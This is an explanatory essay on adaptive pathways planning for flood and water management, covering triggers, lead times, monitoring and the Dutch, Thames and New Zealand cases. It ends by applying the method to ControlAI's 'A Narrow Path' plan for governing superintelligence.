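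For larger sets of pathways, computers can group similar routes. Earlier researchers grouped whole pathways and used an average or typical one to represent each group. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026), which covers computer-generated plans for energy systems, instead groups the states that a system passes through, regardless of the year. If one pathway reaches a certain mix of technologies in 2030 and another reaches it in 2050, both pass through the same state. Planners then have fewer things to compare, and differences in timing do not hide the similarity. The paper also identifies the conditions under which each strategy has the lowest regret, meaning that it falls least short of the best choice for the future that occurs, and compares these conditions to adaptation tipping points.

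Pruning weak measures early can remove good routes. Medium ships on the Waas fail in 2004, only a year after the current policy, so a planner who pruned this way would drop them. Yet combined with small-scale dredging, they keep the river open until the end of the century even in the severe climate, and this combination is one of the three preferred continuations. A computer search of flood measures for the same river also brought back measures that researchers had earlier discarded.

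A search can also remove a pathway because it ignores a criterion on which that pathway does well. The 2016 search counted casualties, damage and cost, so it would have removed a pathway that did slightly worse on all three but left more room for wetlands before any conservationist saw it. Analysts can guard against this by testing combinations of measures before they discard single ones, and by keeping pathways that come close to the best, but they then have more pathways to examine.

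## Signposts, triggers and decision points

Planners who have a pathways map also need to know when to switch measures. They watch a signpost, such as sea level, and begin a prepared response when it reaches a set value, called the trigger. The tipping point is when the current measure fails its objective. The decision point is the latest moment at which planners can choose the next measure and still have it working by then. The time between these two points is the lead time, which is how long a measure takes to work once planners decide to use it.

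### Setting a trigger

The hypothetical storm barrier meets its standard until the sea has risen 50 centimetres. Suppose a replacement takes 20 years to design and build, while the sea keeps rising. If conditions change at a steady rate r, the lead time is L and the tipping point is c, the highest safe trigger is

c − rL

For the two steady scenarios, this gives:

| | Fast rise (85 cm by 2100) | Slow rise (35 cm by 2100) |
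|---|---|---|
| Rise during the lead time | 17 cm | 7 cm |
| Highest safe trigger | 33 cm | 43 cm |
| Decision point | About 2039 | About 2123 |
| Tipping point | 50 cm, about 2059 | 50 cm, about 2143 |

The right trigger depends on how fast the sea rises, which the council has to estimate. If it sets the trigger at 43 centimetres and the sea rises fast, work starts in about 2051 and the town spends 12 years below its standard. If it sets the trigger at 33 centimetres and the sea rises slowly, the replacement is ready 29 years early. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, paying that early more than doubles the present cost.

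A shorter lead time makes the estimate less important. If the replacement took only five years, the two triggers would be about 46 and 48 centimetres. Suppose design, permits and land purchase take eight of the 20 years. If the council completes them in advance, it can put off construction until the sea has risen 40 centimetres, which gains it eight years in the fast scenario.

No trigger works when the lead time is very long. In the fast scenario the sea rises 51 centimetres in 60 years, so with a lead time that long the council would have had to decide before the rise began. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, accept that waiting for a signal can be too risky for flood defences that take a long time to build, and that governments may have to decide on them upfront.

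The formula also assumes steady change. In the scenario where the rise accelerates to reach 85 centimetres by 2100, the barrier lasts until about 2077 and the decision point is about 2057, when the sea has risen only 27 centimetres. A trigger of 33 centimetres, which is right for a steady rise to the same level, would come more than five years too late. The council must therefore watch the rate as well as the level. It also needs time to confirm the reading and agree on a response. If that takes five years, the trigger in the fast steady scenario falls from 33 centimetres to 29.

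Each possible successor has its own decision point because lead times depend on the measure and on whether builders must clear away an old structure or can build on it. If the town could raise its quay walls in eight years instead of replacing the barrier, it could leave that choice until about 2051 in the fast scenario. But by then it would have missed the 2039 decision point for a new barrier. A council that keeps postponing can lose its slower options without voting on them, unless it accepts some years below the standard.

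Some decisions can wait because people agree on the first step. Haasnoot and colleagues drew preferred pathways for the IJsselmeer under three outlooks, one favouring government control, one environmental protection and one free markets. All three pathways could start with more efficient water use, and they diverged only later.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A timely signal leaves enough time to prepare and build the next measure. A reliable monitoring system is unlikely to raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Timeliness and reliability conflict because collecting more years of data makes it easier to tell a trend from natural variation but leaves less time to build.

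The 2018 paper proposes grading signals by their significance level, the probability that natural variation alone would produce a trend at least as strong as the one observed. A level below 5 per cent would count as a strong signal, 5 to 15 per cent as moderate, and 15 to 25 per cent as weak. A weak signal may be enough to start research or design work, while a large investment usually needs a strong one. Planners might still act on a weak signal if the measure takes 20 to 30 years to build and delay could do great harm, especially if projections show the same trend.

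A significance level of 5 per cent means that an unchanged river would produce data this extreme 5 per cent of the time. Haasnoot and colleagues make the common mistake of interpreting it as a 95 per cent probability that conditions are changing. That probability also depends on how plausible a change was beforehand.

The chance of a false alarm grows with each review. Suppose the climate has not changed and a council carries out five independent tests. If it acts on signals at the 5 per cent level, it has a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. At the 25 per cent level, the chance is 76 per cent. Real reviews reuse much of the same data, so the actual chance is somewhat lower.

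The evidence needed before acting depends on the costs of acting needlessly and of acting too late. If designing a barrier needlessly would waste €10 million and designing it too late would cost €100 million, starting the design is worthwhile on average once the probability that the town needs it exceeds one in eleven. If the two mistakes cost the same, the probability has to exceed one half. The same reading can therefore be enough to justify hiring engineers but not starting construction.

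### Why the policy target can be a poor signpost

The quantity in a plan's objective may change too rarely to be a useful signpost. If a river has a 1 in 1,250 chance each year of reaching a critical level, the chance that it will do so at least once in 30 years is 2.4 per cent. If the yearly risk doubles, that chance is still only 4.7 per cent. In either case, officials who wait for such a flood will probably not see one in those 30 years.

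Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015), in *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation illustrated for water management*, tested possible signposts for the Rhine. They reshuffled weather records from 1961 to 1995 to create artificial daily river flows for 2001 to 2100. Twenty of these series had no climate change, 20 had moderate change, and 20 had stronger change with much drier summers. A signpost gave a signal when its value fell outside the range of the 20 series without climate change. For low flows under the stronger change, the signals came at these dates:

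| Signpost | Signal in half of the series | Signal in all series |
|---|---|---|
| Average flow from July to October | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days a year with flow below 1,200 m³ per second | 2029 | 2050 |
| Total yearly shortfall below 1,800 m³ per second | 2029 | 2046 |
| Number of times the national drought committee would become active | 2065 | 2079 |
| Low flow expected once in ten years | 2078 | 2096 |

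Average summer flow gave the best signal, even though it is not a policy target. The drought committee, which advises on water management once the river falls below official limits, would have given a signal about 40 years later. The once-in-ten-years low flow was even worse because its signal could appear and then disappear.

Under moderate climate change, none of these five signposts gave a signal in even half of the series, so the absence of a signal is weak evidence that nothing is changing. The researchers found no clear signpost for high flows. The number of days above 6,000 cubic metres per second eventually gave a signal in many series, but probably too late to adapt.

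The date of a signal also depends on the statistical test. The 2018 paper used the same stronger climate scenario with a formal test at the 5 per cent level, and projected no signal from average summer flow until around 2035 to 2045. That is 11 to 21 years after 2024, about as long as it takes to replace the imaginary barrier.

The 2015 study also tested the artificial records in workshops. Participants saw one series in stages and decided after each stage whether to act against floods. Almost all chose to do nothing up to 2050. When two extreme flows appeared before 2075, everyone wanted to act immediately, but no more appeared in the last 25 years of the series. Some participants concluded they had invested too late or in the wrong thing.

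In more than 50 rounds of a simulation game, players tended to respond to floods after they happened. In one session, analysts from the Dutch Delta Programme saw 50 years without serious flooding, and one of them concluded that no measures were necessary. Two extreme flows followed between 2055 and 2060. Participants found floods the most convincing evidence of climate change and often took a large one as proof, but they could not tell which series included climate change. Average summer flow would have been a better indicator.

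### Designing a monitoring system

The Delta Programme set up a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and society to watch for changes that might affect its plan. The 2018 paper describes the design method in five steps:

1. Planners list the plan's main decisions, tipping points and critical assumptions.
2. They identify developments that could force a decision or undermine an assumption.
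3. They choose signposts for those developments.
4. They check whether each signpost is measurable and can give timely and reliable signals.
5. They select a combination that will also convince the people who have to act.

One critical assumption was that no more than 18,000 cubic metres of water per second can enter the Netherlands along the Rhine, because at higher flows the river would flood in Germany first. If Germany raised its dikes, Dutch planners might have to prepare for larger floods even if the climate stayed the same. Monitoring only rain and river levels would not detect the change in Germany's dikes.

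Haasnoot and colleagues recommend combining environment signposts, which track outside conditions such as global average sea level, with performance signposts, such as flood damage, which track how well the objective is being met. Environment signposts tend to give earlier signals, while performance signposts tend to persuade officials more. As a compromise, the programme counts how often storm surge barriers close and how often an alarm warns that they may have to. Alarms are more frequent than closures, so a trend should show up in them sooner.

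Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, describe the same trade-off in more general terms. A signpost's value depends on its relevance (how closely it tracks what planners need to know) and on how accurately planners can estimate it from the data. Raso and colleagues tested this by using flow records of the Niger River at Niamey, the capital of Niger, to apply an invented adaptive plan to the years from 1985 to 2013. The levees could hold back 2,000 cubic metres per second. If floods became more frequent than once in 25 years, the city would raise the levees to hold back 2,700.

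Raso and colleagues compared two signposts, both derived from the highest flow of each rainy season. One was the average of these peaks over 15 years, and the other was the highest peak in 25 years. The average started to climb in 1997, while the maximum stayed below its range of possible trigger values until 2010. By 2012 both were above their ranges. They regard the average as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation.

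The test also shows how easily an analysis can leave out lead time. The trigger values marked when the flood risk became unacceptable, so they were closer to tipping points than to triggers. A city that waited until 2012 would have begun raising its levees when they were already too low. To gain time, it would have had to act on the rise in the average. The two signals were also not independent, since both came from the same yearly peaks. The paper warns that overlapping signposts can create a false sense of confirmation.

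In its early work, the Delta Programme avoided exact trigger values and treated any detected trend as a signal. By 2018, signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios assumed had led to more research but had not brought any measures forward. This is a sensible response to a weak signal, but officials cannot tell from a trend alone when to move from research to construction.

### What happens before and after a trigger

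Monitoring is only useful if planners have prepared something to do. Adaptive Policymaking, from which DAPP took its triggers, distinguishes four types of action at the outset and four responses for later. For the town with the barrier, they might look like this:

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **At the outset** | | |
| Mitigating | Reduce a likely harm from the plan | Build a fish passage, because the barrier will obstruct migrating fish |
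| Hedging | Spread or reduce an uncertain harm | Prepare evacuation routes in case storms are worse than expected |
| Seizing | Use a likely opportunity | Raise the quay walls when the harbour has to rebuild them anyway |
| Shaping | Make success more likely | Keep the site of the next barrier free of houses |
| **After a trigger** | | |
| Defensive | Protect the plan without changing it | Compensate shipping firms if closures exceed ten a year |
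| Corrective | Adjust the plan | Start building the replacement at 33 centimetres |
| Capitalising | Use a new opportunity to improve the plan | Install more pumps if their price falls by half |
| Reassessment | Redo the analysis because its assumptions no longer hold | Draw a new map if experts conclude that the sea could rise two metres by 2100 |

The categories overlap and are mainly useful as a checklist, so a planner need not worry much about the labels. A council that thinks only about corrective action may forget to reserve the building site, and then be unable to carry out its prepared response when the trigger comes.

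At the IJsselmeer, planning rules could keep open the option of raising the lake's water level, and subsidies could encourage farmers to grow crops that need less fresh water. Haasnoot and colleagues also suggest having plans ready for a dry year, when the public is more likely to support large changes. A drought can therefore be an opportunity to act even if it is poor evidence of a trend.

### Who monitors and who may act

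In *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (2017), Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues studied how monitoring might work for the Delta Programme's fresh water plan around the IJsselmeer. In 2014 they interviewed six people from national and regional water bodies, a nature organisation and a farmers' organisation. The interviewees could easily name assumptions that might fail, but found it hard to turn them into measurable triggers. One proposed trigger was that the lake "frequently" supplied less water than the region required. Nobody had defined "frequently", and the authorities would also have had to agree on how much water the region could legitimately require.

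Hermans and colleagues attribute this to two problems. Technical triggers, such as the amount of climate change at which a measure fails, require models and specialist knowledge. Political triggers reflect what people are willing to accept, and officials may keep them vague, as they do with targets, to leave room for manoeuvre. Most of the firm values in the interviews were ones politicians had already agreed, such as a water reserve 20 centimetres deep, or ones interest groups wanted. The nature organisation would accept no decline in species, and warned that by the time anyone noticed a decline it would be too late.

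Specialists can therefore estimate how long the barrier will meet a given standard, but elected representatives should choose the standard. Specialists who choose the trigger alone may settle a political question without saying so, while politicians who choose it alone may pick a value that leaves too little time to build.

The people who collect the information are often not the people who decide. The national government would decide whether to enlarge the IJsselmeer's water reserve to 40 or 50 centimetres, and Rijkswaterstaat, the national water authority, would carry out the decision. Accepting more shortages would involve regional and local water users. Hermans and colleagues recommend identifying who would decide on each future option and what information they would need. They also recommend checking who pays for monitoring, because local bodies may bear much of the cost while national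 ones receive most of the benefit.

The arrangement also has to last for decades. Staff become cynical if the indicators change too often, but a system that never changes can turn into routine reporting that nobody learns from. A fixed list of indicators can also make planners miss effects they did not foresee. People may manipulate a signpost or work around a threshold, as when a water company's engineers split their orders for parts to avoid central approval.

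An advisory trigger commits nobody to act. When the sea reaches 33 centimetres, the council may start to debate whether the measurement is right, whether the old standard was too strict and who should pay. Suppose it postpones the decision for six years, the interval at which the Delta Programme reviews its plans. In the fast scenario, the replacement then arrives in about 2065 and the town has six years of inadequate protection. The delay may look harmless because the barrier is still working when the council decides to wait.

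Preparatory measures can fail in the same way. Hermans and colleagues cite research finding that local governments did not always enforce their own building restrictions, especially when other sites were scarce. If houses go up on the site reserved for the next barrier, the lead time grows, and a trigger that was early enough now comes too late.

Making the response automatic would avoid these delays, but it would commit the town to an expensive project even if the alarm was false or residents had decided they would rather move. A council could instead bind itself to a procedure. At 29 centimetres, for example, a named body would have to check the measurements and release money already set aside for design. The council would then have to vote on construction before the sea reached 33 centimetres, and publish its reasons if it decided to wait.

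## What the method has achieved in flood planning, and its critics

Some governments have used adaptive plans for more than a decade, long enough to see whether they act on what they monitor. Planners working on the Dutch Delta Programme, the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in London and several local plans in New Zealand have changed dates or choices as they learned more. Nobody has yet shown that the results are better than an ordinary plan would have produced.

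### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Dutch call their approach adaptive delta management. STOWA, the research foundation of the Dutch water authorities, lists four principles:

- connect short-term decisions with the long term;
- build flexibility into the solutions;
- work with several strategies and be able to switch between them;
- link different investment plans, so that a city might widen a river while it is rebuilding the waterfront anyway.

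The programme has its own commissioner, long-term funding and a full review every six years, so it is better equipped than most to keep a plan going. But its published maps are simpler than the method suggests. Haasnoot explained in a talk, reported in *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (Maven's Notebook), that each regional plan shows only one pathway because the programme wanted to keep the plans simple. Ideally, each plan would have other pathways behind it in case the future turns out differently. A local official who sees only the published map has something close to a single-path roadmap with a date for its next revision.

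Deltaprogramma (2020) presented the first six-yearly review under a title about holding a steady course. The second review began in mid-2023, according to HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, and reached a very different conclusion. On 7 September 2026 the Delta Commissioner, Co Verdaas, told the cabinet that continuing on the present course was not an option.

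The announcement, Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), explains that the climate is changing faster than planners had foreseen, so they must start preparing now to replace the Maeslant barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges. Verdaas also wants large new pumps, land reserved along the rivers for widening them, and a stepwise change in the IJsselmeer's water level. People in some areas will have to accept saltier water, and some farmers will have to farm differently.

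Sea level sets the limits for some of these measures. The Netherlands lets much of its surplus water flow into the sea by gravity, which becomes harder as the sea rises. The government expects to need pumps instead at IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast, once the sea has risen 40 centimetres, and at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea, once it has risen 80 to 100 centimetres.

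The current Dutch approach to flood protection could technically cope with a sea level rise of at least 3 metres, but the Netherlands is changing its approach long before that limit is reached. One reason is drought. The summers of 2018, 2022 and 2026 were exceptionally dry, and half the country depends on the IJsselmeer for fresh water when no rain falls. Kwadijk and colleagues had pointed to this danger in 2010.

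So far the review has changed what the Dutch are preparing for more than what they have built. For example, the government has not yet decided whether to close or alter the river mouth near Rotterdam. Deltaprogramma (2026) introduces a separate agenda for preparing such large decisions, which are not yet necessary or possible.

Even the smaller measures have run late. Four days before Verdaas's announcement, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026), a report on the programme's fresh water measures from 2015 to 2021. Almost three-quarters of the measures the auditors examined fell behind schedule. The 15 measures in the main water system were three years late on average. Spending reached €513 million, 40 per cent above the budget of €365 million.

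A new decision on the IJsselmeer's water level took effect five years late. It is the closest example in these findings to a switch on the 2013 map. The delays affected monitoring as well as construction, since a project to measure the flow in one branch of the Rhine continuously was four years late. The minister had considered the measures easy to carry out. The auditors found that measures often ran on schedule when the minister shared the cost and regional authorities were involved early enough.

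If delays like these regularly add three years to projects, every decision point on the pathways map should be three years earlier.

The new course will cost much more. Verdaas wants annual spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP, or just over €11 billion, to at least 2 per cent, DutchNews (2026) reported, although even that would not prevent all the damage.

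### Thames Estuary 2100

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames plan in 2012. The plan is meant to protect about 1.4 million people and £321 billion of property from tidal flooding until the end of the century. Its options depend on sea level, but it also sets deadlines based on how fast the agency expects the sea to rise.

Until 2035 the agency and its partners maintain the existing defences, monitor the estuary and safeguard land for later construction. Between 2035 and 2050 they raise walls and embankments. After 2050 they carry out one of seven options for the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that keep storm surges out of central London.

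The first full review moved two of the plan's main deadlines, according to Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023):

| Step | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose an option for the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
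| Have that option in place | 2070 | 2070 |

The measured sea level rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). That is much faster than the average since 1911, but it was in line with the original plan and gave no reason to move the 2070 date. The more notable change was that the agency was having to close the barrier more often.

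Frequent closures of the Thames Barrier leave too little time for maintenance, which makes it less reliable. The closures also harm water quality upstream and obstruct ships, as the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains. With higher walls upstream, the agency could leave the gates open during more high tides. The agency also cited improved climate models that showed a greater risk of flooding, according to the IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding*.

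On the Thames, a performance signpost gave the earlier warning, unlike in the Dutch work on monitoring. An agency that had monitored only tide gauges would have had less reason to bring the work forward.

The earlier decision on the barrier also helps, because it leaves 30 years instead of 20 to design and build whatever the agency chooses. But nobody has switched measures yet. The plan is still in its first phase, and all the options for the barrier remain open.

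Paying for the plan may be harder than revising it. The estimated cost is £16 billion. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that this has risen by about 50 per cent since 2012 and that it is unclear who will pay. The cost has risen partly because of inflation and partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than the agency expected. Faster deterioration also means that defences reach their tipping points earlier, even if the sea rises as forecast.

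### Local plans in New Zealand

A game helped introduce adaptive pathways in New Zealand. In the talk covered by Maven's Notebook, Andrew Warren, who works with Haasnoot, described how officials from municipalities and higher levels of government played *Sustainable Delta*, which gives players experience of planning under uncertainty. Pilot studies followed, and national guidance for councils on coastal adaptation now includes the method. Warren thinks winning this kind of support takes a long time and needs somebody prepared to push for it from the start.

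Curran, Wreford and Logan (2023), in *Decision-making in our uncertain world*, give New Zealand planners a worked coastal example. The threshold is a sea-level rise of 80 centimetres, which the community could not tolerate. The trigger is 50 centimetres, and 20 centimetres is an earlier signal to start discussing the options. Curran and colleagues advise planners to allow time for the slowest of the possible next measures and, if they want to be cautious, to assume the worst-case climate scenario.

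Planners can present alternative pathways in simple tables rather than a metro map, as a 2018 study did for Clifton, on the coast of Hawke's Bay.

Two councils and the national transport agency used pathways to plan how to protect the centre of Hutt City, near Wellington, from Hutt River floods as the climate changed. They shortlisted three measures, which formed six pathways, and compared the pathways using real options analysis and a scorecard. One option cost too much in the short term, so they took two others, options 2c and 4, to the community. They chose 2c, with a review after ten years or when a signal or trigger is reached, whichever comes first.

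The triggers are less definite than the coastal example suggests. Possible triggers for the Hutt include a fall in the level of protection, a change in rainfall intensity and the ability of residents to cope with repeated floods. Engineers can measure rainfall, but somebody has to judge when residents can no longer cope. The ten-year limit is therefore a sensible precaution, because it ensures a review even if nobody agrees that a trigger has been reached.

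Curran and colleagues prefer plans that leave the next measure open until it is needed, but they point out that existing legislation does not support planning without specified actions and end points. Such plans may therefore be hard to fund. A council could name every later step to get the money, but the plan would then be harder to adapt. There is also no way to make sure that future decision-makers follow the plan.

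After ten years of pathways planning in New Zealand, *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (Lawrence, Gallop and colleagues, 2025) still describes an "implementation gap" in climate adaptation, where people know a good deal about the likely effects of climate change but rarely act before they occur.

### Adoption, changed decisions and better outcomes

Evidence that people use a method is different from evidence that it changes their decisions, and neither shows that those decisions turn out better.

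There is plenty of evidence that planners have adopted the method. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) reviewed up to 300 papers and 230 case studies, and found 20 guidance documents worldwide that include the approach. Haasnoot said in a talk that about 40 per cent of the case studies were real-world projects that informed policy and involved stakeholders, which would be roughly 90 projects.

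That is a respectable number for a method first published in 2013, but small compared with the number of long-term plans that governments make. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, 2026) covers the wider family of methods to which DAPP belongs and concludes that practical uptake "remains limited". It attributes this partly to the difficulty of finding suitable tools. The review's search found 28 guides, games and other resources and 16 software tools, but few detailed instructions for applying a particular method.

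There is also some evidence that the method changed decisions. The Thames deadlines moved, and the Hutt councils attached a review to their choice. In Cebu, a water-short city in the Philippines, planners set out to decide the order in which to build new dams, wells and other sources. They found that the city would need many of them by 2040 even with little climate change, and could need all of them before the end of the decade if the change was severe. The city therefore had to look for more sources, which mattered more than the building order.

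Staff at an Australian water utility began a pathways study of sewage sludge because they expected to have too much of it. In early discussions, they found that the bigger risk was a change in the rules that allow farms to spread sludge. The utility then turned its pathways map into a roadmap for the next five to ten years, with key decision points marked on it.

But these cases do not show what the same people would have done with another method. An ordinary ten-year review of London's defences might also have shown that the barrier was closing more often, and an ordinary forecast of water demand might have alarmed officials in Cebu. The adaptive plan for the Thames did make it easier to respond, because the agency already had deadlines it could move and had safeguarded land for the work.

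*10 years of adaptive pathways planning*, Haasnoot's summary of the 2024 review, credits the approach with speeding up adaptation, generating new ideas and revealing path dependency, where early choices limit later ones. The reviewers include two of the method's original developers. Published case studies may also give too favourable a picture, since planners have little reason to write up a map that nobody used.

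The clearest claim of a better outcome concerns the Dutch drought of 2026. Water authorities and other governments had set aside €800 million for fresh water measures between 2021 and 2027, such as water storage and streams that meander again. Deltaprogramma reports that the summer's problems would have been considerably greater without these measures. This is plausible, although the programme is judging its own work. The claim also supports the measures more than the method used to plan them. The Court of Audit noted that many of the programme's fresh water measures so far had already been planned before the programme included them, so the country might well have built them anyway.

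Dewar's group at RAND pointed out in 1993 that nobody can prove a planning method works without running a competing plan in parallel. No country has run two flood plans for the same delta, and it is hard to see how one could.

Even a parallel test might reveal little about which plan is better. Suppose two similar towns are far enough apart that their floods are independent. One town's plan leaves a flood risk of 1 in 100 each year, and the other's better plan leaves a risk of 1 in 200. Over 30 years, there is a 64 per cent chance that neither town floods and a 10 per cent chance that only the town with the better plan does. Researchers would need many pairs of towns, or several centuries, to tell the plans apart by their floods.

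Researchers can use computer models to test competing plans against the same simulated futures, as they did for the fictional Waas river. But such models leave out the budget disputes and slow permits that delay real projects, unless someone builds them in.

Researchers can check much sooner whether officials noticed changes in time, decided before the decision point and kept the later options open. The Thames plan has done well on these checks so far. Dutch officials noticed the changes and revised their programme's course, but carried out many of its measures late. This doesn't prove that either plan will keep people safer, though a plan that failed all three checks would be unlikely to.

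### Small steps and postponed decisions

Critics argue that adaptive pathways encourage small steps where a region needs a transformation. The method lets a council easily extend its current policy by raising a dike slightly, then raising it again. Each step costs less than moving a neighbourhood, but the cost of switching to another policy keeps growing.

The method's developers reply that a long-term map makes people discuss large changes earlier than they otherwise would. The Dutch government is exploring four strategies for a much higher sea level. It could keep the rivers open behind higher defences, close them off and pump their water out, build a new coastline further out to sea, or adapt buildings and relocate some people. In the 2024 review, Haasnoot and colleagues also see a role for backcasting, or working backwards from a transformed future, so that planners do not only extend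 the present.

A pathways map can include relocation, which answers the charge that the method cannot handle transformation, but including it does not mean anyone will relocate. The Dutch held a steady course in 2020, then declared it untenable in 2026. That could mean the review system works, or that the first review was too cautious. A fair test would be whether the government now reserves the land that the larger options need.

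Critics also complain that planners may call a decision flexible when they are only postponing it. One critic quoted by PreventionWeb fears that the Thames Barrier could easily have to close 50 times again, which it was not designed to do, and argues that slow planning now will cost more later. The Environment Agency has answered that it will draw up a roadmap for choosing the barrier's future, which could lead to a decision before 2040.

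Postponement can be valuable. A study of flood risk in Miami found that local flood works or raised ground would in some cases delay tipping points by several decades. That delay would give authorities time to learn how high the sea is likely to rise before deciding how far to raise the land.

A flexible plan differs from an evasive one in having a deadline for the postponed decision, someone responsible for making it, and money to keep the options open. The Thames plan has a deadline and a responsible agency, and it safeguards land, but its funding is uncertain.

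### Disputed thresholds, conflicting interests and missing data

Thresholds are partly political, as Haasnoot acknowledges, because they depend on how much risk people will accept. Dutch politicians have been slow to set them for fresh water. In 2013 the ministry's goal was too vague to test, and in 2026 the Court of Audit was still asking the minister to make the goals for water shortages more concrete. Deltaprogramma (2026) promises targets for the availability of water. Although the method did not cause this vagueness, it has not removed it, and without a target nobody can tell when a fresh water measure has failed.

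Another objection is that a route may be robust for one group and not for another. For example, closing off the river mouth near Rotterdam might give inland farmers better protection from salt whether the climate changed a little or a lot, but a shipping company might prefer an open river in all the same scenarios. Running more scenarios would not resolve their disagreement.

The method's developers accept that pathway designers have paid little attention to such conflicts. They suggest that analysts identify where the conflicts arise and that governments build trust and align people's incentives. Compensation could help, as could starting with a step that suits everyone. The Dutch plan for the IJsselmeer will need measures like these, because changing the lake's level means altering water inlets and marinas for the benefit of people who live elsewhere.

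Monitoring is easy to neglect because it costs money every year and usually finds nothing new. The Dutch programme has its Signal Group and the Thames agency has more than a century of tide records, but a small council may have neither. Curran and colleagues list monitoring infrastructure as a possible extra cost of the method. Developers of DAPP have themselves called for more work on carrying out and monitoring plans in places with few resources, since they did much of their early work on large national studies.

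Zorita, Milde and colleagues (2025), in *Extending from Adaptation to Resilience Pathways*, object that pathways often leave out disaster risk management. A town on the right pathway for 2080 may still need an evacuation plan for next winter. Planners can add one as a hedging action, but the pathways map does not prompt them to.

### When the method is useful

Haasnoot recommends the method where people could come to regret a decision, but does not regard it as a "silver bullet". Curran and colleagues think a standard cost-benefit analysis may be enough for a measure that will not last long. They find that DAPP works best when one deeply uncertain condition changes in a single direction, as sea level does. It is harder to apply to rainfall, because several wet years can follow several dry ones. A town exposed to both floods and landslides may need a version designed for multiple hazards.

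The method's authors consider it particularly useful under these conditions:

1. The uncertainty over the planning period is large enough to affect the decision.
2. People can carry out a measure quickly relative to the rate of change, and the system has time to adjust.
3. The available solutions are flexible.
4. Planners can choose between alternatives or make the decision in stages.
5. Measures will reach their tipping points within the planning period.
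6. Path dependence matters, so that a choice made now affects which choices are possible or affordable later.
7. The consequences of the decision last a long time.
8. Planners can detect the relevant trends.

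## Redrawing a single-path AI roadmap as a pathways map

AI governance meets several of these conditions. Experts disagree about how fast AI will advance, early choices can rule out later ones, and the consequences could last a very long time. It is much less clear that governments can act quickly relative to the rate of change. In 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI more capable than humans across a wide range of tasks), published a plan that follows a single route.

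### The three phases of A Narrow Path

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts from a desired future in which people control AI and use it to end disease and extreme poverty. ControlAI asks what response to the risk of human extinction would work for at least 20 years and leave the world stable. It works back from there to three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions that stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
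- **Phase 1, Stability.** They build an international oversight system, so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo the national measures.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, and engineers use this knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

Phase 1 assumes that the main AI countries already have Phase 0 rules, because otherwise international inspectors would have little to inspect. Phase 2 assumes that nobody has built superintelligence and that the international system is still working. Phase 0 also depends on Phase 1, because a law in one country cannot stop a developer in another. The 20 years will therefore last only if other countries join in time.

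In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called the figure of 20 years "a forcing function" because it made ControlAI check whether its measures, if all were in place, would prevent superintelligence for that long. He compared this to working through a mathematical proof. The plan estimated that without such measures, superintelligence would arrive in 3 to 15 years.

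The chain is more flexible than the numbered phases suggest. Miotti expects governments to build the institutions and scientists to lay the foundations within the same 20 years, so the phases have to overlap. Some policies also have backups. ControlAI would use computing power as a rough measure of a model's capability, but developers can improve a model without using more computing power in training. Regulators would therefore also compare models with remote workers. A model that outperformed them would face the same rules as one above the computing threshold.

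### The argument for branching

The case for adding branches to such a plan has four premises:

- A chain fails if any one of its links fails.
- Planners cannot be sure that the distant links will hold.
- Other measures could replace at least some of the links.
- Keeping those substitutes available costs less than the failure they might prevent.

ControlAI does not divide its plan into links, but six things have to go right. Each has a possible substitute, and some of these are already in the plan:

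| What has to happen | What might replace it |
|---|---|
| The main AI countries pass laws against dangerous development | Orders from a president or an existing regulator |
| Regulators can recognise a dangerous model by testing it | Limits on computing power |
| Other countries adopt similar rules | Export controls by the few countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines |
| Inspectors can check that countries comply | Monitoring devices built into the chips |
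| The agreement lasts for two decades | Limits on the size of data centres, so that a country that leaves needs years to catch up |
| Scientists learn to control powerful AI in that time | A longer ban, with specialised AI tools in the meantime |

If each of the six links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, as in the earlier example of a backward chain, all six hold about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If each link also has a substitute that works 80 per cent of the time and fails independently, a link and its substitute both fail only 4 per cent of the time, so the plan succeeds about 78 per cent of the time (0.96⁶ ≈ 0.78).

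Real substitutes are rarely independent. If q is the chance that the substitute fails when the main measure has failed, the plan's chance of success is (1 − 0.2q)⁶:

| Chance that the substitute fails too (q) | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 78% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 100% | 26% |

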